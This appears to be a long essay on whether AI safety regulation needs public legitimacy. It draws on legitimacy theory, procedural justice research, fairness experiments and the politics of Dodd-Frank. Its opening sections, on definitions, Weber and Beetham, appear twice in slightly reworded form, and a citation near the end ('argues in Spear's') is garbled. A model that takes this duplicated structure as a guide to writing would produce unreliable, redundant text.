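# Does AI Safety Regulation Need Public Legitimacy? Unfair Gains, Public Support and Enforcement

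## What legitimacy, enforcement and AI safety rules mean

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These rules may require developers to test their systems, report dangerous incidents or halt a system that proves unsafe. They are recent, and most apply to a few very rich companies. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether the rules can work without public acceptance, and many people expect those companies to keep most of the money AI earns.

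Public opinion on AI regulation looks contradictory. In *UK Compass*, a report on a YouGov survey of British adults from December 2025, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control the technology, and 68% expected AI mainly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from several years and finds a similar mix in the United States and Britain, with broad support for regulation but little faith that either companies or governments would regulate AI well on their own. These findings could be read as a mandate for strict regulation or as a warning that the resulting rules will carry little authority. Which reading is better depends partly on how one defines legitimacy and enforcement.

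### Belief in a right to rule

Legitimacy is the belief among those governed that an authority has the right to make a rule and that people ought to obey it. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Weber observed that people obey for many reasons, including habit, affection, ideals and material advantage. He thought that even together these were an unreliable basis for a system of authority, which normally also requires a belief in its legitimacy. That belief may rest on the legality of a set of rules and of the officials who hold office under them, on the sanctity of tradition, or on the exceptional qualities of a leader. An AI regulator can rely only on legality, because it is too new to draw on tradition and people don't obey standards agencies for their charisma.

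Weber's concept is descriptive. It concerns what people believe, so a thoroughly unjust regime could be legitimate in this sense. Philosophers more often use the word normatively, for power that is morally justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats the two uses separately. Whether companies will follow a safety rule is a question about behaviour, so the descriptive sense is the one that matters for enforcement.

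David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is nothing more than belief, he argued, then a government that loses it has merely run a poor publicity campaign, and one would have to put the collapse of the communist regimes in 1989 down to bad public relations. For Beetham, power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of beliefs they already hold. His example is the British electoral system. Voters' ideas about representation had stayed the same, but the system was producing parliaments further and further from the votes cast, and its legitimacy was weakening before anyone said so aloud. He set three conditions, and gave each kind of failure its own name:

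- Power conforms to established rules. Where it breaks them, it is illegitimate.
- Both the powerful and their subordinates can justify those rules by beliefs they share. Where they cannot, there is a legitimacy deficit.
- Subordinates express consent through actions, such as voting or signing an agreement. Where they withdraw it, by protest or disobedience, Beetham speaks of delegitimation.

Legitimacy comes in degrees. In its broader sense, "legitimacy deficit" means any gap between the authority a body claims and the authority people grant it.

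Beetham holds that the requirement of shared justification is met only if power visibly serves a general interest and not just the interests of the powerful. Perceived unfair gains (the belief that a few people collect AI's benefits while others bear its burdens) are therefore an obvious problem for AI companies. They become a problem for the regulator only if people also think the regulator works for the companies. Some people do, including a health service clinician in one of the *UK Compass* focus groups, who described the British government's position on AI as "written by the tech industry that they're regulating". The effect of unfair gains on the regulator's legitimacy therefore depends largely on how many of the people who resent the industry also suspect its regulator, which is an empirical question.

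Beetham also thought that researchers should judge whether a government is legitimate by checking the law, the society's current values and the public acts by which people give or refuse consent, rather than by asking people whether it is legitimate. I think this dismisses surveys too quickly, because people still act on their beliefs about legitimacy when deciding whether to comply.

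## What legitimacy, enforcement and AI safety rules mean

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as requirements that developers test their systems, report dangerous incidents or halt a system that proves unsafe. These rules are recent, and most apply to a small number of very rich companies. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether the rules can work without the acceptance of the public, many of whom expect a wealthy few to keep most of the gains from AI.

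Public opinion on AI regulation looks contradictory. In *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 YouGov survey of British adults, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, 68% expected AI mainly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control the technology. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier surveys and finds broad support for regulation in the United States and Britain, but little faith that either companies or governments would do it well on their own. These findings could be read as a mandate for strict regulation or as a warning that the resulting rules will carry little authority. The choice between these readings depends partly on how one defines legitimacy and enforcement.

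### Belief in a right to rule

Legitimacy is the belief among those governed that an authority has the right to make a rule and that people ought to obey it. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Weber noted that people obey out of habit, affection, ideals and material advantage, among other reasons. He thought that even together these were an unreliable basis for a system of authority, which normally also depends on a belief in its legitimacy. That belief may rest on the legality of rules and of the officials who hold office under them, on the sanctity of tradition, or on a leader's exceptional qualities. An AI regulator has to rely almost entirely on legality, because it is too new to draw on tradition and people don't obey standards agencies because of their leaders' exceptional qualities.

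Weber's concept of legitimacy is descriptive. It concerns what people believe, so an unjust regime could be legitimate in this sense. Philosophers more often use the word normatively, for power that has a moral justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats the two uses separately. Whether companies will follow a safety rule is a question about behaviour, so the descriptive sense is the relevant one for enforcement.

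The British political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is nothing more than belief, he argued, then a government that loses it has merely run a poor publicity campaign, and one would have to put the collapse of the communist regimes in 1989 down to bad public relations. For Beetham, power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of beliefs they already hold. His example is the British electoral system. Voters' ideas about representation had stayed the same, but the seats that parties won were drifting further from the votes cast, and the system's legitimacy was weakening before anyone publicly acknowledged it. He set three conditions, and gave each kind of failure its own name:

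- Power conforms to established rules. Where it breaks them, it is illegitimate.
- Both the powerful and their subordinates can justify those rules by beliefs they share. Where they cannot, there is a legitimacy deficit.
- Subordinates express consent through actions, such as voting or signing an agreement. Where they withdraw it, by protest or disobedience, Beetham speaks of delegitimation.

All of this comes in degrees. More broadly, a "legitimacy deficit" is any gap between the authority a body claims and the authority people grant it.

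Beetham holds that an arrangement of power meets the requirement of shared justification only if people can see that it serves a general interest and not simply the interests of the powerful. Perceived unfair gains (the belief that a few people collect AI's benefits while others bear its costs) are therefore an obvious problem for AI companies. They become a problem for the regulator only if people also think the regulator works for the companies. Some people do think this. A health service clinician in one of the *UK Compass* focus groups described the governing party's position on AI as "written by the tech industry that they're regulating". How much perceived unfair gains damage the regulator's legitimacy depends on how many people go from resenting the industry to suspecting its regulator, which is an empirical question.

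Beetham also thought researchers should judge a government's legitimacy by examining the law, the society's current values and the public acts by which people give or refuse consent, rather than by asking people whether it is legitimate. That is probably too harsh on surveys, since people's beliefs still influence whether they comply. But his objection is fair for AI polls, which mostly record wishes and worries. Those are at best indirect evidence of whether anyone would treat a particular safety rule as binding.

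### Having a say and getting results

Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to give two reasons why democratic government should create a duty to obey. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, where a rule originates in what citizens want, so in obeying it they follow a law of their own making. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, where a rule deals with a common problem that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Scharpf's *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003) adds that good performance on one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for a deficit in the other.

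Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy between Scharpf's two categories. It concerns how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process of governing is. This is close to procedural fairness, which concerns whether a decision was made fairly, with a hearing, neutrality and reasons. Distributive fairness concerns whether people share benefits and burdens justly, however the decision was made. A rule can have high output legitimacy without improving distributive fairness. For example, a testing requirement can prevent a disaster while leaving the tested company's shareholders as rich as before.

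Safety rules have a hard time earning output legitimacy because, when no disaster happens, citizens have no obvious way to tell whether a rule prevented one. Part of the appeal of giving people a say is that they can see it without waiting for results. Hermanns and colleagues surveyed 292 people in the European Union and the United States about AI regulation and found that respondents combined the two kinds of concern in patterned ways rather than simply trading one against the other. The Europeans put more weight on precaution and fairness, and the Americans on competence and performance, but with so few respondents this regional contrast is only suggestive.

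### Support, trust and salience

Arguments about AI and the public often run legitimacy together with support, trust and salience. These can all move separately.

Supporting a rule means wanting it, while seeing it as legitimate means accepting that it binds even when one would rather not have it. Poland around 1990 shows the difference. Beetham recounts how the communist government repeatedly failed to carry through economic reform, in part because it lacked the standing to ask for the short-term sacrifices, such as price rises, that reform required. President Jaruzelski, who had led that government, said in May 1990 that it had become possible to demand sacrifices because the new government enjoyed public confidence. Price rises were presumably still unpopular, but a different government was now asking people to accept them.

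Trust is the expectation that a body will act competently and honestly. A person can distrust a body and still accept its right to rule, as many British respondents seem to do when they distrust the government on AI but want it to legislate. A policy researcher in the *UK Compass* focus groups reasoned that only government can make rules, so people must demand that it become capable of making them. Trustworthiness does not guarantee legitimacy either. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) argues that a government may deliver the services it promised and follow fair procedures, and still lack legitimacy, because people also need a widely accepted justification for its power. Support for oversight also depends on which body would carry it out. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans strongly favoured oversight of the most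 powerful AI systems, but preferred multinational or public-private partnerships to the US government as overseers.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that nearly 8 in 10 registered American voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But when an AP-NORC poll compared issues in autumn 2026, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Voters can call AI regulation urgent and still vote based on grocery prices, and politicians know this.

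### What safety rules ask, and of whom

A typical AI safety law requires a developer to write down how it will manage severe risks, to test its most powerful models for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to guard the models against theft, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Some proposals add outside auditors, licences, or a power for officials to halt a system. The duties fall on the companies that build the most capable models, which both the European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI identify mainly by how much computing was used to train them. Safety rules impose almost no duties on ordinary users, unlike taxes and speed limits, which millions of people can quietly evade, or laws on deepfakes and hiring software, which apply to individuals and employers across the economy.

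Scharpf argues that the need for legitimacy grows with the importance of the interests a policy goes against. Most citizens would not notice a testing requirement, but an order to switch off a system that millions of people rely on for their work would demand much more of them and need a much better justification.

### Enactment, compliance and survival

A rule is enforceable if a legislature can enact it, companies obey it or are penalized for breaking it, and it survives later attempts to repeal it. The public could contribute something different at each stage.

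Public support and salience matter most at the enactment stage. Legislators have limited time, and industry lobbyists follow AI bills all year. Public support helps shield legislators who vote yes from criticism, but voting no becomes politically risky only when the issue is at least somewhat salient to voters. Legitimacy in the strict sense matters less at this stage because there is no rule yet for anyone to accept or reject.

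Compliance depends more directly on the companies and on the officials who police them. Weber observed that ruling many people normally requires a reliable staff, and a safety regulator likewise needs inspectors, lawyers and judges who take its mandate seriously. Beetham argued that the powerful can do without legitimacy where the quality of their subordinates' work doesn't matter, as with most historical slavery, or where the relationship is so distant that little passes between them. Where results depend on willing and careful work, coercion alone produces passive non-cooperation and work to rule. By that reasoning, a regulator can probably get a hostile company to publish a safety document by threatening a fine. An honest search for dangerous behaviour in a model is harder to compel, because the company's engineers know far more than the inspector about where to look. The engineers' view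 of the rule may then matter more than the general public's. The public can add pressure on politicians to fund the regulator, and anger when a company escapes punishment.

Once enacted, a rule still depends on electoral politics to survive. Legislatures often make regulators independent so that temporary majorities cannot interfere, but Scharpf points out that this independence usually rests on ordinary legislation. If an agency's choices stay in conflict with things a political majority cares about, the majority can reverse them or take the independence away. A higher level of government can also override state or local law through preemption. The public might defend a rule it regards as rightful, but if it is indifferent, those funding a repeal campaign would face little public opposition.

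### Strict precondition or contributing cause

The claim that safety rules need legitimacy can mean two things. The strong version is that rules cannot be enforced without legitimacy, however large the fines. One clear case of an effective rule that the people it governed did not see as rightful would refute this. The weaker version is that legitimacy is one of several things, along with penalties, budgets and the companies' own interests, that make enforcement more likely, cheaper or more durable. A single counterexample would do little to refute this version. Testing it requires comparing similar rules that differed in legitimacy, and such comparisons are much harder to find.

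The classic theorists mostly support the weaker claim. Weber accepted that people often submit out of opportunism, self-interest or helplessness, and that some rulers are secure enough to drop even the pretence of legitimacy. Beetham says that power without legitimacy need not collapse, since incentives and sanctions can hold it in place. But it then needs far more coercion and, with no other defence, can fall very quickly once the coercion weakens. He points to Eastern Europe after Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer intervene. Scharpf comes closer to treating legitimacy as a strict precondition, at least for liberal states. He writes that without shared beliefs in legitimacy, government would either be ineffective or have to turn the country into a police state.

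Scharpf is writing about government as a whole, though, and his argument may not apply to a single AI law. Beetham stresses that a legitimate authority can expect obedience even from people who disagree with a particular law. People may therefore accept an unpopular safety rule because they see the legislature that passed it and the courts that apply it as legitimate. Dreksler and colleagues warn that governance which ignores what people think about AI risks losing legitimacy and effectiveness. That is a weaker claim than saying AI rules fail without public legitimacy. Anyone making the stronger claim has to specify whose belief in legitimacy is missing, whether those people reject the rule, the agency or the state, and at which stage the rule then fails.

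There are three competing views on whether AI safety rules need public legitimacy. One is that safety rules need public consent, and that rules without it will meet resistance or repeal. Another is that anger over unfair gains strengthens oversight, because people who resent the companies want stricter regulation of them. The third is that rules on a few large developers can work without broad public consent if the law is sound and the penalties are real.

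## The view that safety rules need public consent to hold

No government has enough inspectors to watch everyone, so most rules depend on people following them when nobody is checking. Those who think AI safety rules need public consent start from this fact. They expect that people will evade rules they resent, that legislatures will eventually repeal those rules, and that the resentment will grow as a few companies visibly get rich. The theory comes largely from Margaret Levi's work on taxes and military service and from the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on police and courts.

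### Consent with conditions

Levi (1998), in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, argued that citizens of democracies consent conditionally. They are more likely to accept a costly demand if they believe that both the government and other citizens are treating them fairly. Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, writes that the government, for its part, has to provide the goods and services it owes people, make and apply policy fairly, and be competent enough to catch free-riders. Catching free-riders also helps people trust each other, because a taxpayer can't check whether millions of strangers are paying and mostly has to trust the tax office to find those who aren't. In a Berggruen Institute interview, *Reports of U.S. Democracy's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Levi spoke of "the feeling of being a sucker" that comes from doing one's share while others do not.

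One of her examples is Canada in the two world wars, when Anglophones volunteered in high numbers and Francophones almost not at all. Many Francophones thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and that the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. They also worried, reasonably, about receiving military orders in a language that not all of them understood. Their weaker ties to Britain may explain part of the difference, but the example still shows two groups under one government responding very differently to the same request.

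Levi sees a similar pattern in the Covid-19 pandemic, when groups with more confidence in an agency were more willing to follow its advice on distancing, masks and vaccines. She adds that poorer people also complied less because some could not afford to miss work, which means non-compliance is not always a protest.

### How private enrichment could break the bargain

People may see AI founders and investors becoming very rich while their own wages stall or their electricity bills rise. Levi observes that people who fall behind while others get ahead sometimes feel that the government has betrayed them. If they also see AI executives meeting ministers and funding campaigns, they may decide that the government's real bargain is with the companies. They would then see a safety law as something the industry arranged, perhaps to shut out smaller rivals, and would have little reason to accept its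 burdens or defend it.

People could also lose faith that others are doing their share if they think companies are escaping the burden of a safety rule. A rule may delay a useful product or take away a system that people rely on for work. They will accept this more readily if the companies lose something too. If the companies keep getting richer and treat fines as a business expense, the people who lost the product will feel taken advantage of.

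The weak point of this view is that a company can get rich without free-riding. If it earns billions while obeying a testing rule, it has done everything the rule requires. In theory, contingent consent breaks down only if people think that the company is cheating or that officials are not enforcing the rule against it. Angry people may ignore this distinction, but we can't tell from the theory alone whether they do.

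Levi's cases also involve demands on citizens, who can refuse to enlist or hide their income. AI safety rules fall on developers, so ordinary citizens can withhold little except their votes and political support. The theory therefore applies more directly to whether a rule survives politically, and to measures that affect the public, such as an order to shut down a popular system, than to whether a company files its safety reports.

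### Tyler's study of Chicago

Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) asked whether people comply because they fear punishment or because they think they ought to. According to Hamilton's *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), interviewers questioned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone for about 25 minutes in the spring of 1984, then questioned a random 804 of them again a year later. Tyler studied how personal experience affects people's views of the law using respondents who had had something at stake in dealings with the police or courts (652 in the first round and 291 in the second). Repeating the interviews helped him separate the effect of an encounter from the opinions people already held.

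Tyler (2001) reports in *Obeying the Law in America* that people's own morality had the strongest influence on everyday compliance, followed by legitimacy and then the perceived risk of punishment. Legitimacy depended heavily on procedural fairness. Tyler lists four things people look for in a procedure: a chance to give their side, neutral decisions based on facts, respectful treatment, and officials who are honest and consider their needs. He also interviewed people who had appeared in Chicago's traffic court, where judges commonly dismissed minor cases because they thought the trip to court was punishment enough. Motorists whose cases were dismissed paid no fine and got no record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence.

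Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, combined the two theories and applied them to African survey data. In their model, trustworthy government and fair procedure create a sense of obligation, which leads people to comply. If the model holds for AI, a regulator known for fairness could expect people to obey even its unpopular decisions, while one that people think the industry controls would have to rely on penalties.

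### What later research found

Hamilton admired the study, especially its repeated interviews, but had doubts about how far it could go. The results from those interviews rested on the smallest samples and most needed replication, and other causal models might have fitted the same data. She also noted that revolutionary leaders tend to talk much more about unjust outcomes than about procedure. She suggested that fair procedures may give a government more time, but perhaps not once its citizens are too short of food.

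Later research has confirmed the correlations more clearly than the causal claims. Chan, Bradford and Stott (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, pooled 123 studies covering about 201,000 people and found that people who think the police act fairly also tend to see them as legitimate. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept this association but see no good evidence that getting police to treat people more fairly raises legitimacy and thereby increases compliance with the law. They argue that family, community and history shape people's beliefs about the police over a lifetime, and that a few polite encounters won't change those beliefs.

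Newer tests give them some support:

- Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, ran a randomised trial on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge and Houston. Officers on half the streets had 40 hours of training in fair treatment. They behaved more fairly and made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime was 14% lower than on the comparison streets. Residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police barely changed. The training may have worked, then, but apparently not by the route Tyler's theory predicts, although untrained officers still did up to half of the policing on the streets in the trial.
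- *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) reports three rounds of interviews with 617 people, mostly from high-crime parts of Baltimore. There was little sign that seeing the police as fair made people feel more obliged to obey later. There was some sign of the reverse, but only between the second and third rounds.
- *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop. How the officer behaved affected how legitimate they thought the police were, but not whether they said they would comply.

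These results count most against the idea that an authority can quickly earn obedience by treating people more politely. The link between legitimacy and compliance has held up better, including in studies that followed the same people over time. This suggests that much of a new AI regulator's legitimacy will depend on what people already think of government, whatever the regulator does in its first years.

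### From motorists to companies

An AI safety regulator deals with corporations, and few researchers have tested Tyler's theory on them. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) made the first quantitative attempt, using Australian nursing homes. Government inspectors rated each home on 31 standards of care and returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The researchers then compared changes in the ratings with the directors' opinions of the inspection process. Homes improved more when their directors felt they had some control over the process, for instance because inspectors had listened to their side. Directors' opinions of its consistency, impartiality, respect for rights and the chance to correct mistakes had no significant effect. The directors gave these opinions after the second inspection, so some may have remembered the process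 more kindly because their homes had improved.

The same study shows how an organisation's resentment can harm other people. A trade association director in the United States told the researchers that a nursing home owner who thinks a fine unfair will "spite the bureaucrats by cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". An AI company that resented a penalty might similarly pay it out of its safety team's budget rather than its profits.

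*Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) used hypothetical scenarios to study how business professionals would respond to environmental rules. Fairness and legitimacy mattered only for managers who had direct contact with regulators. That could make the theory more relevant to AI than to most industries, because a regulator that oversees a handful of developers can deal with all of them in person.

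This research does not clearly favour heavy fines as an alternative either. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed 410 chief executives and found partial evidence that those who expected inspectors to detect violations complied more. The expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. But these executives ran small organisations that faced a narrow range of sanctions, and a large AI company might respond differently to a fine based on its worldwide revenue.

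Levi's point about doing one's share may apply to companies better than Tyler's point about fairness. Rorie and colleagues note earlier research suggesting that penalties for offenders reassure other firms that cheating brings no competitive advantage. An AI developer that delays a model for testing has the same worry that its rivals will gain by cheating. If so, the rules depend on the companies' consent, and companies could respect a regulator that the public distrusts. Showing that *public* consent is necessary takes a further argument, most likely that politicians will not fund or protect a regulator the public doesn't care about.

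### A say or a share

The claim that unfairness erodes legitimacy comes in two versions. In the procedural version, people reject rules because companies and officials settled them without listening to anyone else. The remedy is to give the public a say through hearings, published reasons, consultation that can change the rule, and a regulator independent of the industry. In the distributive version, people reject rules because the wider arrangement gives them too little, even if officials consulted them. The remedy is to give them a share of the money through taxes, payments or public ownership.

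The wrong remedy could waste a lot of effort, because a citizens' panel on model testing would not satisfy people whose complaint is about money, and an annual payment would not satisfy people who think lobbyists wrote the law. Tyler's evidence favours giving people a say. He argues that people from different economic and ideological groups disagree about what a fair outcome is but largely agree about fair procedure, which would make procedure easier to get right in a divided country.

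Hamilton's potatoes suggest the opposite. If many people lose their jobs to AI, they may feel that a hearing doesn't make up for the lost income. Whether procedural or distributive fairness matters more may also vary by country. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors*, on policing in Guangzhou, notes that distributive fairness usually matters less, but that an earlier Chinese study ranked it higher. All of this evidence concerns how police treat people and communities, which is very different from the question of who owns the world's most valuable companies.

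### The view as people apply it to AI

Sargent and colleagues apply the argument to institutions, writing that if people want oversight but distrust the body that provides it, "governance regimes may face resistance even when they are technically sound". This is a version of the procedural worry, since it concerns who governs. They rely on earlier writing about technology and trust for the claim that public acceptance is often crucial to regulation. Their own survey measured which overseers Americans prefer and could not show that a distrusted overseer fails.

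Campaigners for AI safety rules make a more political version of this argument. Companies lobby while legislators draft a law and after it passes, and they have most influence when an issue is technical and few voters are watching. Once voters start asking candidates about it, weakening a safeguard can lose politicians more votes than industry donations can win back, so an organised public keeps safeguards in place. Supporters cite Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful content on internet platforms. Over half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament rejected repeal and the government has since strengthened the law. Supporters attribute this to concern for children across the political parties. This version depends more on public support and attention than on legitimacy, because voters who fear the industry can defend a rule even if they think little of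 the regulator.

Donald Trump has given a version of this argument that rests only on sharing the gains. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported in June that Trump was exploring government stakes in American AI companies, reasoning that if Americans can benefit from AI's success they "will like it better". That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that they would support safety rules or that a public stake would help a safety regulator. People with a stake in AI companies might want fewer rules, since a delayed model would lower the value of their holding. They might equally expect more care from companies they partly own.

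### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against this view would be a safety law that most people thought unfair or written by the industry, but that officials enforced for a decade at ordinary cost and no legislature seriously tried to repeal. Several such laws would weaken even the modest claim that consent makes enforcement easier. The view would also be weaker if legislatures repealed popular rules about as often as resented ones.

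The claim about unfair gains could be wrong even if consent matters. If people who learn that AI's profits are going to a few investors lose no confidence in the regulator, or want stricter rules as a result, private enrichment is not eroding legitimacy in the way the argument needs. The two remedies could also fail separately. The procedural version would be weakened if giving the public a real say raised trust but did not change companies' compliance or the rule's chances of repeal. The distributive version would be weakened if payments made AI more popular but did not make people more willing to accept a delay for testing.

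## The view that anger over unfair gains strengthens oversight

People who resent an industry's profits may want stricter rules for it, whatever they think of the officials who would enforce them. If so, the wealth of AI companies could help safety regulation by giving voters a reason to care about a technical subject that few would otherwise follow. Supporters of this view can cite experiments in which people give up money to punish greed, and cases in which public anger overcame a rich industry's lobbying. The best-documented case is the law that followed the 2008 bank bailouts.

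### Paying to punish an unfair split

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers offer much more than they would need to if responders cared only about money and so accepted any positive offer. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected about 16% of offers. Responders reject low offers much more often. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the game for a day's wage in 15 societies, including Siberian hunters, Kenyan farmers and residents of Missouri. Across these societies, 56.5% of responders were willing to reject an offer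 of 10%.

The same researchers tested whether bystanders would pay to punish. This is closer to politics, because most voters have not personally lost money to an AI company. Suppose one player has $100 to share with a second player, who has no say, while a third player watches with $50. The third player can spend $10 to take $30 away from the first. About two-thirds paid to punish when the first player shared nothing. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms*, found almost the same proportion, and their bystanders punished more heavily as the split became more unequal.

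These results vary a great deal with the setting. In five of the 15 societies, fewer than 15% of people would reject a 10% offer. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* reports that rejection rates approach zero when the sums are large enough. *When resources run short* found that people spent less on punishing unfairness under economic scarcity, so workers who lose income to AI might be less willing to pay for punishment. But voters give up very little by supporting a rule, which may make punishment easier in politics than in the laboratory. The larger difference is that the first player in these games has done nothing to earn the money, whereas many people will think that a company's founders deserve at least some of their wealth.

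### From the bailouts to the Dodd-Frank Act

The financial crisis led to $700 billion in taxpayer bailouts for firms such as Citigroup, Bank of America and the insurer American International Group (AIG). In March 2009 the public learned that AIG, which had received about $170 billion in federal aid, had paid $165 million in bonuses. *Outraged Americans Want AIG Bonus Money Recovered* (Morales, 2009) reported a Gallup poll in which 59% of Americans said they were outraged and 76% wanted the government to block or recover the money. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans held each view. In a later Gallup poll, 46% said AIG's executives were most to blame. Far fewer blamed Congress or President Obama, even though Obama had reportedly known of the bonuses before the story broke.

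Within days, the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90% tax on certain executives' bonuses at bailed-out firms, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. House Passes Measure to Recoup AIG Bonuses* (2009). A Republican senator then blocked an initial attempt to pass a similar bill in the Senate. The tax would have punished the people voters were angry with, but it did not regulate banks and would have done little to prevent another crisis.

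The broader reform took more than a year. Obama proposed it in June 2009, using a 90-page plan by White House and Treasury officials, and the House passed a version in December. Senate Republicans were still blocking debate in April 2010 when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, sued the investment bank Goldman Sachs for misleading investors in mortgage-linked securities. Eleven days later, Senator Carl Levin publicly questioned the bank's executives.

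Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, political scientists who wrote *Billionaire Backlash*, a book on corporate scandals, consider this hearing decisive. Culpepper described it to Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* Levin's staff had searched about two million emails and found bankers discussing how much of a "shitty deal" they had sold to a client. When Levin asked the bank's finance chief how this made him feel, he replied that it was unfortunate to have put it in an email. The hearing turned a complicated conflict of interest into a story that voters could follow. The next day, Senator Tom Harkin raised unfair gains directly, contrasting traders who "walked away with fortunes" with the millions of Americans who had lost jobs, savings and homes (Congressional Record, 2010).

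On the day of the hearing, HuffPost reported, Republicans attacked the Goldman executives and then voted again to block the bill. But by the end of April, according to Bloomberg's *New Finance Rules Become Real With Emanuel Saying 'Just Do It'* (2010), Senator Susan Collins had told her colleagues she could not keep voting against a debate. The filibuster ended, and the Senate passed the final bill in July. Barney Frank, who led the bill through the House, said "public opinion kicked big money's ass".

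The Dodd-Frank Act set up a consumer protection bureau for financial products, a council of regulators and a procedure for winding down large firms that fail. It also limited banks' trading on their own account. Few of the people outraged by the AIG bonuses were probably asking for a wind-down procedure, but they got one because officials had already designed it and attached it to a bill that had become hard to oppose. Anger was only part of the explanation, since Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House had learned from its long fight over health care.

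Lobbying still shaped the result. Car dealers won an exemption from the consumer bureau, negotiators dropped a $19 billion fee on banks, and the largest banks stayed as large as before. In a Bloomberg poll at the time, most Americans doubted that the new rules would prevent another crisis. The law passed anyway, so a safety law can be enacted amid strong public anger and weak public confidence.

### What happened when the anger faded

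In May 2018 President Trump signed a law that loosened the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act for mid-sized banks by raising the threshold for automatic stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018), banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion would still face stress tests by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which could also choose to apply other strict standards to them. Banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion would escape almost all of the stricter standards. The largest banks remained covered, and most of Dodd-Frank survived.

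Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks that benefited, collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, but also concluded that the way it had loosened its rules after the 2018 law had "impeded effective supervision". The law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) points out that the Federal Reserve's inspector general was less critical of the looser rules, blaming them for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The rollback probably contributed to the failure, but how much is disputed.

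Culpepper expects lawmakers to act in the heat of a scandal and companies to whittle the rules away once the public has moved on. Privacy campaigners in California found one way to slow the weakening. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered signatures for a ballot measure on data privacy when a scandal broke in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of as many as 87 million Facebook users. State legislators passed a privacy law themselves so that they could amend it later, and technology companies began working to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart put a stricter measure on the ballot, with a clause allowing amendments only if they strengthened it, and about 56% of voters approved. The companies responded by promoting weaker laws in other states, including Virginia, where Culpepper says Amazon wrote the bill.

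### From anger at AI companies to safety rules

Applied to AI, the argument is that public anger at a particular company will draw more attention to AI and make inaction more damaging for politicians. Safety rules could then pass as part of a wider package, as the wind-down procedure did in 2010.

One of the scandal researchers argues in Spear's that people find it hard to stay angry at a system and instead blame a person or organisation that represents it. The AI industry has many well-known people and firms that could be blamed in this way. But their wealth alone is probably not enough to bring about reform, since the scandals that led to reform involved a firm doing something that most people considered wrong.

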